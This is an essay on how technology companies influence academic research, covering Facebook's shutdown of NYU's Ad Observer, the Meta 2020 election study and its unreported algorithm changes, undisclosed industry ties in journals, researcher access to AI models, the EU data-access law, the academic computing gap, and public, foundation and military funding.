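Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University tried to study Facebook without asking for its data. They built Ad Observer, a browser extension that sent them copies of the political adverts seen by volunteers who installed it. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts and platform access. In *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People's Privacy*, Clark (2021) wrote for Facebook that the project had collected data by "unauthorized means" and that the company had acted in line with its privacy programme under the FTC order.

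Samuel Levine, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau, objected in a public letter to Mark Zuckerberg. He wrote that it was inaccurate to suggest the order had required this action, and noted that Facebook had since admitted this. Fortune (2021) quotes him as saying that the order didn't stop Facebook from "creating exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest".

In NYU Tandon School of Engineering's *We research misinformation on Facebook, it just disabled our accounts*, Edelson and McCoy said they collected identifying information only about advertisers and accused Facebook of using privacy as a pretext. Facebook had some reason to worry about outside tools, since Cambridge Analytica's data had also come from an app that people installed willingly. But the FTC, which had punished Facebook over that scandal, thought an exception was possible. *The Risks of Industry Influence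 in Tech Research* says that Facebook sued the project, but Facebook's announcement describes only the loss of accounts and access.

Refusing a company's money does not prevent it from interfering with research. Edelson and McCoy were studying Facebook without its cooperation, and Facebook could still disrupt their work by closing their accounts.

Other researchers have since used browser software to run experiments as well as collect data. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed the order of posts for 1,256 people on X during the 2024 US presidential campaign (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, 2025). For ten days, a language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democracy, and the software moved them up or down the feed. This shifted people's feelings about the other party by about two points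 on a 100-point scale. X didn't have to approve the design, but the method reaches only people who agree to install the software, and a company can break it by changing its website.

### The joint study of the 2020 election

The largest experiments still need the company. In 2020, Meta and 17 outside academics began a joint study of how Facebook and Instagram affected the US presidential election. They agreed on unusually strong protections:

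- Meta paid the costs of the research but gave the academics no money for taking part.
- The lead academics had the final say over the analysis and the text.
- Meta could not block a result from publication.
- The researchers registered their analysis plans before they had the data.
- An outside observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, watched the collaboration and reported on it.

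Wagner attended more than 500 hours of meetings and interviewed 41 people. He wrote in the journal Science in 2023 that the studies were rigorous and trustworthy, but that they had "independence by permission" and that the project should not be a model for others.

He explained why in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023). Meta kept the raw data on individuals, so the academics had to rely on its staff to run the code. Meta could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds. It let the academics test changes such as switching off an account, but not invent new features that might make the platform less harmful. The academics all came from the Social Science One network, so one could argue that Meta had already vetted them.

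The academics also didn't always know what they could ask for. One team wanted data on who was connected to whom, and believed Meta had refused. After Science had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher said it would have been possible to provide such data. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was a misunderstanding. Former employees had told him that Meta's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything.

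Meta's researchers also recommended finishing the experimental papers first, and told Wagner they expected these to show the smallest effects. As a result, the first headlines suited the company. But the experiments were also the quickest to analyse and the easiest to publish in a leading journal, so the academics had good reasons to agree.

When the first four papers came out, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said they added to research showing little evidence that the company's platforms alone cause harmful polarisation. Wagner thought this went beyond the findings, and pointed out that no serious researcher had claimed social media was the only cause. The academics had persuaded Meta not to release Clegg's statement before the papers, but they couldn't control its wording.

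### The 63 emergency measures

In one of the four papers, Andrew Guess and colleagues compared Facebook's usual algorithmic feed with one that put the newest posts first. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. The share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed, which suggested that the algorithm was protecting people from misinformation.

But Meta had changed the algorithm during the experiment. Around the election, it introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures to limit false claims about voter fraud, and the paper didn't report them. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) estimated that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% while the measures could have been active. They concluded that the measures might explain much of the difference.

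By a rough calculation, the ordinary algorithm would still have done better than the newest-first feed without the measures, but by about 22% to 32% rather than the 41% the paper reported. For every 100 units of untrustworthy content in the newest-first feed, the algorithm's feed contained 59. If the measures cut the algorithm's figure by 24% throughout the experiment, it would otherwise have been 59 / 0.76, or about 78, which is an advantage of 22%. If the measures applied only from 3 November, or for 51 of the 91 days, the advantage would have been about 32%.

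This calculation assumes that the measures caused the whole fall and didn't affect the newest-first feed. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently. Bagchi and colleagues rated news outlets, whereas Guess and colleagues counted posts from users with repeated reports against them. Nobody outside Meta knows exactly when most of the measures started or what each one did.

Meta said it had been open about the measures, and the original authors stood by their conclusions, according to Courthouse News. Guess and colleagues had also warned in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. But that warning applies to any such experiment, and readers couldn't learn from it that the system had changed partway through this one. In December 2024 Science published a correction to the paper, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*.

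*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* compares the measures to fitting filters on a factory's chimneys only while someone measures its pollution. The comparison describes the effect on the results well but may suggest the wrong motive. Meta had an obvious reason to limit false claims about a contested election, whether or not anyone was running an experiment.

Bagchi and colleagues used data that Meta had supplied through Social Science One to find the problem. Permission can therefore help critics as well as the company, as long as different people have access to overlapping data. When Bagchi and colleagues wrote, Facebook had not updated that dataset since 2022.

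### The result on Trump votes

Critics also object to how the project's researchers decided which results counted as significant. For *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (2024), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They paid 27% of participants $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks before the election, and the rest $25 to stay off for one week.

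The researchers scored each person's vote as 1 for Trump, −1 for Biden and 0 for anything else. Leaving Facebook reduced the average score by 0.026, equivalent to 1.3% of people switching from Trump to Biden. The p-value was 0.015, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise 1.5% of the time if leaving Facebook had no effect. That is below the usual threshold of 0.05, but the researchers had committed to correcting for testing many outcomes. The corrected figure, or q-value, was 0.076, so they reported that the effect was not significant.

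*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* contrasts this study with a 2010 well-being study in which Facebook's researchers accepted p-values below 0.1. By that standard, the result on Trump votes would have counted as evidence that Facebook affects elections.

The correction was still right, because Allcott and colleagues tested eight main outcomes on each of two platforms. If neither platform had any effect and the 16 tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%.

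The q-value estimates the share of accepted results that are false alarms. If none of the 16 effects were real, about 16 × 0.015 = 0.24 results would have a p-value of 0.015 or less by chance. Three results were that strong, so about 0.24 / 3, or 8%, of them might be false alarms. The researchers used a refined version of this calculation, which gave 7.6%.

At least six of the 16 results would have passed a threshold of 0.1 without correction. One of these favours Facebook, since people who left it scored slightly lower on political knowledge.

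Even so, missing the corrected threshold doesn't show that there was no effect. Matthew Gentzkow, one of the lead authors, called the effect on votes "not tiny", according to Nieman Lab. The paper's summary mentions the effect, so readers can see it despite the correction. But people's opinions of Trump hardly changed, which makes a real shift in votes less likely, and the votes were self-reported.

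The experiment's short length is a bigger problem than the threshold. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge that if Facebook makes people more hostile over ten years, five or six weeks away may not undo it. The same limit applies to a later paper from the project, *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2025), which found no detectable effects from removing political adverts for six weeks.

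### Who has ties, and who declares them

Allcott and colleagues disclosed that nine of the academic authors had financial relationships with Meta, such as grants, consulting fees or shares. Such disclosures are unusual in this field. Bak-Coleman and colleagues examined 295 papers on social media from Science, Nature, PNAS and four related journals in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, published in January 2026.

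They looked for disclosable ties, meaning company ties recent enough that the journal's rules require authors to declare them. The period was three years for Nature, four for PNAS and five for Science. They counted funding from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, employment at those companies, and papers written with their employees.

| Group | Share with a disclosable tie |
|---|---|
| All papers, through at least one author | 49% of 295 |
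| Papers that declared no competing interests | 42% of 227 |
| Individual authors | 21% of 1,210 |
| Academic editors | 34% of 80 |
| Reviewers who agreed to be named | 30% of 82 |

Only 20% of the papers revealed a company link in the authors' affiliations, the acknowledgements or a competing interests statement. A reader who relied on the papers alone would therefore have missed more than half of the links. Authors with long-standing ties were not clearly more likely to declare them.

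The 49% is the share of papers with at least one author who had a tie to a company, not the share that companies paid for. The most common tie was earlier work with a company employee. When a fifth of authors have ties, a team of four authors chosen at random would include at least one with a tie about 61% of the time. A tie to Google counted even when the paper was about Twitter. Some authors may honestly have thought that an old paper with a Microsoft researcher wasn't a competing interest.

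However, the study probably undercounted company funding. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked editors' CVs, public records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded the editors. Gifts, shares and consulting seldom appear in such records.

A small group of academics had most of the contact with companies. For each author, the researchers added up the years of funding or collaboration with each company, so two years with both Meta and Google counted as four. The average was 1.27 years, but one person had 33, and the top tenth of authors accounted for 79% of the total. Authors with six or more papers in these journals almost always had a tie to a company. Companies may seek out prominent researchers, or company data may help researchers become prominent, and the study can't show which.

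Those researchers also help decide what gets published. Editors with ties handled 35% of the papers that had an academic editor, and no published paper disclosed an editor's tie. Of the papers these editors handled, 11% came from their own current or recent co-authors. The study found no such case among editors without ties.

The researchers estimate that about 80% of the papers had a tie through an author, editor or reviewer. This is the weakest of their main figures because most reviewers are anonymous, and the researchers assumed that these reviewers had ties as often as the 82 who let journals name them. The safer figure is 66%, the share of papers (194 of 295) with a known tie through an author or editor.

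Ties were about as common as expected in three of the five topics the study compared: mental health, political behaviour and social networks. Research on why people share misinformation had more ties than expected, and research on how platforms behave had fewer. The misinformation papers got about half as many citations each as the platform papers, but there were nearly twice as many of them, so the two topics had similar total influence among academics.

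The results may not apply to less prestigious journals or to machine-learning conferences. Bak-Coleman and colleagues withheld their data because it would identify individuals. Others could repeat the work from public sources, but they can't check which ties the team counted. The team declared its own ties in detail, including a $50,000 Meta grant that listed one author, who received no money from it.

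### What registration and disclosure can fix

Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses and planned analysis before seeing the results. It worked well for the Trump votes, because nobody could accuse the researchers of choosing a strict threshold after seeing a result that embarrassed Meta. Guess and colleagues' preregistration didn't help with the emergency measures, because Meta hadn't registered what its algorithm would do. Bagchi and colleagues want companies to disclose major changes to their algorithms, which would address that problem directly.

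In a registered report, a journal reviews a study's plan and promises to publish the results whatever they are. This stops the journal from rejecting dull results and makes it harder for a company to suppress unwelcome ones. But a company that already holds the data can check the answers first, then offer academics only the questions whose answers it likes.

A company can also limit what researchers can study by withholding some of the data. The Center for Open Science, a non-profit that promotes these practices, has worked with Meta to give selected labs data on teenagers' use of Instagram. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* reports that the labs can't ask for the content the teenagers saw. Meta's own research had found that content related to eating disorders made up 10.5% of the feeds of teenagers with body image problems, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. The labs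 couldn't study this difference without data on content, even if they followed their registered plans perfectly.

Preregistration and open data can also put independent researchers at a disadvantage. They often have to reanalyse old data, which some advocates of preregistration consider unsuitable for preregistering, and API terms may forbid them to share that data. A journal that treats both practices as marks of quality may therefore favour companies' studies.

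Disclosure helps readers judge a study's researchers, but not the data those researchers received. Readers could not have learned from the nine declared ties in the election project that 63 measures were active. Journals should enforce their disclosure rules and also ask who produced the data, who could refuse requests for it, and whether the company saw the results before it agreed to take part.

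### Access to AI models

Outsiders can test a chatbot more easily than a social media feed. OpenAI and Anthropic both give outside researchers free credits for such tests, and normally don't reserve the right to review the papers. Some companies also publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds. Researchers can download these models, and the company can't take the copies back.

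Safety research on a company's private models is riskier, because the company's terms usually forbid users to bypass a model's safeguards, and researchers have to try to bypass them to find out whether they work. The company could close their accounts, as Facebook did with the NYU team. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbour", under which AI companies would promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test models in good faith and report problems responsibly.

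Some tests require an unreleased model or one without its usual safeguards, and for these the company chooses the testers and negotiates the terms. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. It disclosed that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. Those terms protected the researchers' independence less than the ones in the election study, where Meta could not block a result. Readers can't rule out that OpenAI changed METR's conclusions, though the terms don't show that it did.

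The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI sets a better standard. Companies that sign it promise to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, and not to retaliate when evaluators publish their findings. The companies can delay publication for up to 30 business days, or longer in exceptional cases. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. The code mainly concerns severe dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, so it offers much less to a psychologist studying whether chatbots make people lonelier.

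That psychologist needs data about users, so AI researchers are in the same position as those who study social media. In March 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a four-week experiment with 981 people. Those who used ChatGPT more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, though this might be because lonely people use it more. OpenAI also used software to analyse nearly 40 million real conversations, which outsiders could not have done. The company was willing to publish an unflattering finding, but it also decided what to look for in the conversations.

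Researchers can get some conversations without the company's help. The WildChat project collected about a million by offering people free use of a chatbot if they agreed to share what they typed. But people who know that researchers will read their messages may leave out the most private ones, which matter most for a study of loneliness.

### A legal right to data

King and Persily wanted governments to require companies to share data with academics, and the EU's Digital Services Act now does so for the largest online platforms and search engines. Researchers have been able to apply for non-public data since 29 October 2025. The process works as follows:

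1. Researchers apply to a national regulator, which checks their qualifications, their data security and whether they need the data.
2. If the regulator approves, it orders the company to provide the data.
3. The company has 15 days to ask for a change, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets. It must suggest another way to meet the request.
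4. The regulator decides, and the researchers must publish their results free of charge.

The research has to concern serious risks to people or society in the EU, or what companies do to reduce them. A separate rule lets researchers, including those at non-profits, collect data that is already public. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made access to public data too difficult, and in December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing such access.

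With these rights, Social Science One would have had a regulator to settle its dispute over privacy law, and Papakyriakopoulos would have had somewhere to appeal. But a regulator can't easily tell whether a dataset is missing half its users. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee who leaked its internal research, told the European Parliament that companies should have to explain the data they hand over, including the queries they used to extract it.

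The law also gives researchers a right only to data. They can ask for the results of tests a company has already run, but they would still need its permission to change its feed for a new experiment on the scale of the election study. The law covers an AI model only when it is part of a platform or search engine that the Commission has designated as very large, so many AI products fall outside it.

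To get non-public data, applicants must disclose who funds their research and show that they are independent of commercial interests. An old student fellowship from Google may not matter, but a professor whose current project depends on Meta's money would have trouble showing independence in a study of Instagram. Refusing a company's money may now make it easier for researchers to use this right to get the company's data.

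## What could replace company money

A professor who turns down Google's money still has to pay doctoral students and buy computing time. Public grants, private foundations and the armed forces could each cover some of the cost. How much a lab would lose depends mainly on how much computing its research needs.

### The gap in computing

Companies had far more computing power than universities even before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, 2023) reported that companies produced 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. By 2021, company models were on average 29 times as large as academic ones. US government agencies outside defence spent $1.5 billion on academic AI research that year, while companies worldwide spent more than $340 billion on AI. This comparison exaggerates the spending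 gap because the company figure is global and includes products as well as research.

Universities have since fallen further behind. The largest academic computing project in US history, a facility at the University of Texas at Austin, will cost the NSF $457 million over ten years. A single large cloud company now spends about that much in days, rather than the weeks estimated in *Building the AI-Forward Research University* (Kothari, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Meta reported about $72 billion of capital spending for 2025, or nearly $200 million a day, which would cover the facility's ten-year budget in under two and a half days. Even if only a quarter of Meta's spending went on computing for AI, it would take just over nine days.

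Suppose a lab has a computing budget of $100,000 a year and can rent an H100, a chip Nvidia makes for training and running AI models, for $2 an hour. The lab can afford 50,000 hours, enough to keep five or six chips running all year. Meta used about 31 million H100 hours to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, a language model it released in 2024, which would take about 600 years of the lab's computing budget.

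Academic researchers can train small models, though. In *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues found that four chips could train Pythia-1B, a small language model, in 18 days. Its makers had used 64 chips for three days, nearly three times as much chip time. Pythia-1B would make a poor chatbot, but researchers can learn a lot from it about how language models train.

### What a small lab can study

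Colin Raffel, a machine-learning professor at the University of Toronto who used to work at Google, often hears from academics in despair because someone in industry has told them their work is irrelevant. In *Academic Research Does Not Exist To Serve Industry* (2026), Raffel accepts that many methods that help small models stop helping large ones, but he points out that most people who use machine learning work at a small scale, so these methods are still useful to them. He also thinks that limited computing power forces researchers to be creative, and that some of the resulting methods do work at larger scales.

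Raffel's evidence partly supports the critics. About five years ago, his team tested proposed improvements to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and found that most gave no benefit in a new implementation. Two of those that did help have lasted. He concludes that researchers should test a method on many models and in many codebases before they trust it, which takes more computing.

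He mainly objects to the idea that research is useful only if a company can use it. He has deliberately chosen some topics that don't serve industry, such as software that lets scattered communities build a powerful model together without a central company. More recently he has worked on the risks of AI, and he says this work often goes against industry's interests.

Some questions need almost no computing, while others need more than any university has:

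| Question | What a lab needs to answer it |
|---|---|
| How quickly does this optimisation method reach a good solution? | Mathematics and a few small experiments |
| Does this public dataset contain people's private data? | Ordinary computers and patient readers |
| Can a cheaper method match an existing model? | A few chips and a model that anyone can download |
| Does a chatbot give teenagers dangerous advice? | Paid access to the public version |
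| Which abilities appear only in the very largest models? | Enough computing to train several such models, or a company that will share its results |
| Is an unreleased model safe? | The company's permission |

A lab can refuse company money and still do everything in the first four rows. For the chatbot study, it would pay for access that other labs get for free, and for the cheaper method, it might download a model that Meta trained. The lab would then benefit from Meta's spending without giving Meta any control over the research. Refusing would rule out the work in the last two rows, which include some of the questions the public most needs independent researchers to answer.

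### Public computers and private donors

The US government's main answer to the computing gap is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives academics free use of computers, data and AI models. It began as a pilot in January 2024 and has supported more than 800 research projects, according to the NSF. The pilot was due to end in January 2026, as GovExec (2026) reports, but the NSF is turning it into a long-term programme. MeriTalk reports that the pilot still had no permanent status and that senators from both parties have reintroduced a bill to establish NAIRR by law.

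In September 2026 the NSF gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run NAIRR, as Bruch (2026) reports in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*. The award covers a national website, training, user support and coordination. The computing comes from federal agencies, universities and more than 25 private partners, which have included Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. According to the NSF, Voltage Park agreed to give a million hours on H100 chips. If 800 projects shared those hours equally, each could use one chip for 52 days.

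A researcher who refuses company money and turns to NAIRR may therefore end up using a company's donated computers. This still ties the researcher to the company, but only weakly, because the researcher applies to a public programme, which works somewhat like a pooled fund, and owes the donor nothing. The bigger risk is to the programme as a whole, since the donors can stop giving.

In 2021, a government task force was still planning NAIRR when the AI Now Institute and Data & Society, two groups that study the social effects of technology, asked it to pause and consider other investments. Whittaker, a co-founder of AI Now, called the plan "a large subsidy going directly to Big Tech", according to TelecomTV's *US data scientists warn AI research task force*. She expected the government to license the companies' infrastructure, which would make it even more central to national research.

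Companies donated much of the computing in the NAIRR pilot, so it has been less of a subsidy to them than Whittaker feared. But donations can make universities dependent on the donors. A student who learns to run experiments on Microsoft's cloud has a reason to keep using it after the free credits run out.

Her objection applies better to a newer plan. Argonne National Laboratory, a government lab near Chicago, wants to build a centre with 100,000 AI chips, with most of the money coming from private investors and Nvidia as its main partner (Smith, 2026, *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center*). A centre that size could match Voltage Park's million chip-hours in ten hours. Argonne was still asking companies and universities for advice in July 2026, so nobody knows how much time academics would get or what the investors would want in return.

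Governments can avoid this dependence by buying the machines themselves. The British government paid £225 million for Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol with more than 5,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia profited from the sale, but it doesn't decide who uses the computer. The Austin facility in the US follows the same approach. Bennet (2026) reports in *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* that the NSF has also launched a $100 million programme that will start with ten regional computing hubs.

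In June 2026 Britain also announced £60 million for AI labs at Oxford and University College London. Saran (2026), in *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost*, describes this as a grassroots approach from a government that knows it can't outspend large technology companies. The money will most help work like Raffel's, where a good idea matters more than a large computer.

### Science budgets in late 2026

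American academics who want public grants face an uncertain year. The NSF had $8.75 billion for 2026, and President Trump asked Congress to cut that to $4 billion for 2027. A House subcommittee proposed $7 billion, a cut of 20%, according to FABBS's *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF* (2026). In November the Senate's appropriations committee proposed a modest increase, according to McKenzie's *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (2026). The two chambers have until 11 December to agree. Even if they do, the White House budget office can delay the agencies' spending, as it has already done to the NSF, according to Scientific American.

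Joel Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, reports that the NSF's research account had the same total in 2024 and 2026 but was divided differently. The technology and partnerships directorate grew by 46%, while the six traditional research directorates, which include computing, lost a combined 16%. Social science lost the most, at 40%. That cut is a problem for anyone who relies on the independence argument, because social scientists do much of the research on how technology companies' products affect people.

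In July 2026 the White House science office (OSTP) published *Science: A New Golden Age*, which recommends moving support from established universities to individual scientists, startups and new research organisations. The office also wants universities to spend less on overheads, such as buildings and computer support. If a university's overhead rate is 50%, a grant with $1 million of direct costs can bring it another $500,000. Cutting the rate to 30% would reduce that by $200,000.

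The plan's main project is the Genesis Mission, which is supposed to double the productivity of American research through AI, according to the White House's *OSTP Director Releases Landmark Report and Recommendations for Renewing American Scientific Discovery* (2026). Burt (2026) reports a headline figure of $5 billion for the mission in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*. Eos reports that the plan also calls for closer ties with private industry, so a researcher who moves from company grants to public ones may still have a company as a partner.

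Boykey Sidley (2026) describes the plan in *Crossed Wires* as diverting billions from universities to AI-driven research platforms, and thinks it is nearly certain to happen in full. That seems too confident, because Congress controls the budget, and even the House subcommittee proposed $3 billion more for the NSF than the president had requested. Parts of the plan could help academics who refuse company money. For example, it would let a single reviewer back an unconventional proposal that a panel might reject, which could help a critic with an unpopular idea.

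Public funders can put pressure on researchers too. *White House Calls for Science Funding Shake-Up* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that Democrats at a July hearing questioned whether the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy was overriding the National Science Foundation's decisions on grants. The office's director, Michael Kratsios, denied that it had reviewed individual grants. If the office was overriding those decisions, researchers who replaced company money with federal grants could still be subject to politicians' preferences.

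Private foundations are another option, but much of the money they spend on AI research comes from technology fortunes. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, funds Schmidt Sciences. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of research on AI safety, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* warns universities against using money from "the same billionaires who back big tech" to compete for star researchers. These foundations don't sell products, so they have less at stake in a study's result than a company does, but their grantees look less independent if the donor still owns shares in the company they study.

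### Military money

The US Department of Defense was arguably the first major funder of AI research and is still one of the largest. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) reports that Carnegie Mellon University gets 42% of its research funding from the department. An American machine-learning lab that gives up company money may find military grants the easiest replacement.

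A military grant removes the conflict of interest with Meta for a researcher who studies Instagram. It doesn't help a researcher who refuses company money to avoid contributing to harm, unless they think the military's work is more defensible than the company's.

Many academics accept military money for basic research, which is done without a particular use in mind, but refuse it for applied research such as work on weapons. Widder and colleagues tested that distinction against the Department of Defense's calls for proposals. They downloaded 46,175 documents from the government's grants website, of which 9,292 came from the department. Keeping only the PDFs left 7,187 documents from 2007 to 2023.

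They used software to find the documents worth reading closely:

1. A searchable database let them look for terms such as "AI" and filter the results by date or agency.
2. A program grouped calls whose titles differed by only a few characters, which revealed programmes that the department repeats every year or so.
3. A topic model, which sorts text by the words that tend to occur together, divided the documents' contents into 40 themes.

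They then read three long-running basic research programmes, along with calls about AI from DARPA, the department's agency for ambitious new technology.

The calls for basic research often mentioned military purposes. A 2024 call for faculty fellowships invited "blue sky" research without specific applications, but required it to be "related to long-term national security needs" and aimed to train students for the defence workforce. Another call, for research at historically Black colleges, suggested that work on laser sensing could support "field artillery targeting". A Navy programme funded basic and applied research together and barely distinguished between them.

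Widder and colleagues also found a recurring argument they call "one small problem". The department praises a technique, points out a weakness that matters in combat, and offers money to fix it. In one funding call, the department praised reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, for its success at games such as chess and Go, but doubted whether it would work on practical problems.

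The department was slow to apply this argument to deep learning, the kind of AI behind today's models. In 2017 and 2018 it complained in its calls for proposals of deep learning's "crippling fragility", and several calls barred researchers from proposing it. By 2020 the department was citing the "success of autonomous cars on US roads" as evidence for machine learning, although most such cars were still being tested.

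DARPA's calls were more openly military. In 2010 it wanted a camera for unmanned vehicles that could recognise actions, such as a vehicle approaching a checkpoint, and report anything unusual. One diagram showed the system predicting that a boy with a box would hand it to a soldier. Recognising actions in video is an ordinary topic in computer vision, and a researcher could have worked on it without thinking about soldiers, but anyone who answered this call had to think about the military use.

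Widder and colleagues conclude that the label "basic" lets researchers avoid moral questions about their work. Their evidence shows that calling a project basic doesn't separate it from military aims. But they read selected documents closely and didn't count how many calls mention war, so the study doesn't show whether such language appears in most basic research calls or only some. They also studied what the department asked for, not what it funded or what researchers did with the money. A professor might add a paragraph about battlefields to a proposal and then do the research they had already planned.

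Basic research also made up less than 2.5% of the department's research and development budget in 2022. Basic and applied research together made up less than 10%, and basic research got about a third as much as applied. Widder and colleagues take this as a sign of how small the supposedly innocent part of the budget is. A defender could reply that the military has a separate, far larger budget for building weapons and doesn't need mathematicians to build them.

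### For and against accepting it

Defenders of military funding point out that states need to defend themselves. Ukraine could not have resisted Russia's invasion without weapons, and somebody had to design them. If a democracy's armed forces are doing something legitimate, helping them isn't complicity. Voters can also remove the government that controls those forces, whereas Meta's users can't remove its chief executive.

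Military grants can also be more open than company contracts. Under a 1985 presidential directive, the US government leaves the results of fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible. Carnegie Mellon normally requires that researchers be free to publish military-funded work, although it allows exceptions and some of its separate units do restricted research. The Defense Department also publishes descriptions of the research it wants, so Widder and colleagues could collect thousands of its calls for proposals. Nobody could collect the private conversations that lead to a Google gift in the same way.

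Opponents of military funding reply that researchers can't choose which wars their work will be used in. A government may use a targeting system to defend an ally in one decade and to attack a weaker country in the next. Publishing the work doesn't solve this problem, because armies can also use published research. And a university that depends on the military for 42% of its research money will find it hard to object when the military asks for more harmful work.

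The distinction between weapons research and other military research is also easy to interpret loosely. In an internal debate at Carnegie Mellon, computer scientists counted Crusher, an autonomous vehicle for military use, as research that didn't involve weapons, because the university had not mounted weapons on it. Anyone who thinks being an intermediary is a poor excuse for a company to sell face recognition to the police should find this excuse poor too.

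The case for military money is therefore stronger for some projects and governments than for others. Someone who trusts their country's armed forces can accept an open grant for theory with few worries, but a researcher who left a company over surveillance would gain little by building DARPA's camera.

### Germany's civil clauses

Some German universities have made this decision for all their staff by adopting a civil clause (*Zivilklausel*), which commits the university to research for civilian or peaceful purposes. The University of Bremen adopted the first in 1986, and about 70 universities and colleges have since followed.

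Some of the clauses state only a general aim, while others set up a committee to review doubtful projects. Lawyers disagree about whether a university can enforce a clause against a professor who objects, because the German constitution protects freedom of research. Dual use also makes enforcement harder, since a project on drones for farmers could satisfy a clause and later help an army.

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, politicians have pressed universities to drop their civil clauses. Bavaria banned the clauses in 2024, so the Technical University of Munich, which took Facebook's gift for its ethics institute, can't adopt one. Defenders of academic freedom could object to both policies, because a civil clause stops willing researchers from taking military money and Bavaria's law stops a university's staff from deciding together to refuse it.

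Civil clauses concern the purpose of research, and most don't exclude particular companies. A university with such a clause could take Google's money for medical imaging even if Google also sells AI to an army.

### Companies that work for the military

All six large technology companies named at the start have taken on defence work. In 2022 the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle for a cloud computing programme worth up to $9 billion. In July 2025 it gave OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Meta has let US defence agencies use its Llama models and is developing military headsets with the weapons maker Anduril.

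The companies don't all accept the same terms for military work. In early 2026 Anthropic clashed with the Pentagon because Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Google later signed its own Pentagon deal, according to *Why I Left Google DeepMind* by Alex Turner, a former employee who had campaigned against the deal inside the company. Turner writes that senior managers had insisted Google wouldn't give in. This is one person's account, but it shows why academics shouldn't rely on a company's private assurances about military work.

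A researcher who replaces a military grant with a Google award may still help the military, but only if Google uses the research in something it sells to the Pentagon. Avoiding both leaves mainly civilian public grants and foundations, which are under the most pressure in the United States.

### Who stays at the universities

Companies can still hire a lab's best people even if the lab refuses their money. Meta reportedly offered one AI researcher $250 million over four years (Sanders and Schneier, 2026, *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science*). That is $62.5 million a year, more than the about $46 million the NSF spends annually on the Austin facility.

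Few researchers get such offers, but the broader pay gap has grown too. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) used US census records to follow 42,000 AI researchers over two decades. The top 1% of scientists who publish from industry now earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, five times the gap in 2001. Researchers who moved to industry published less and patented more, so when they leave, other academics lose some of the open research they build on.

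Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin counted 211 AI professors who left North American universities between 2004 and 2018, 149 for industry jobs and 62 to found startups, according to the Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part Two*. In July 2026 Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety division, minutes after winning the most prestigious award in mathematics. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) also reports that Google and Anthropic had hired three leading economics professors since May. All three study how AI affects jobs, and governments need advice on that subject from people the companies don't pay.

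In a September 2026 essay for Lawfare, Bharat Chandar of Stanford and Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas, who chose to stay in academia, worry that knowledge about AI is becoming concentrated inside AI companies, where universities can't see it. They call the companies a "Silicon Tower" and write that their friends and colleagues are leaving to work there. Researchers inside the companies, they write, use models months ahead of anything the public has. They also report that AI agents at OpenAI do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for every day of human labour.

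Professors who stay away from technology companies are easier to trust, but they know less about the companies' newest systems, which is a serious problem for the independence argument. Joining a company gives them more knowledge but means they can no longer judge it as outsiders. Joint posts at a university and a company have offered a compromise. Professors disagree about whether these posts have become rarer, according to Fortune (2025). One at New York University says they have, and blames competition for talent.

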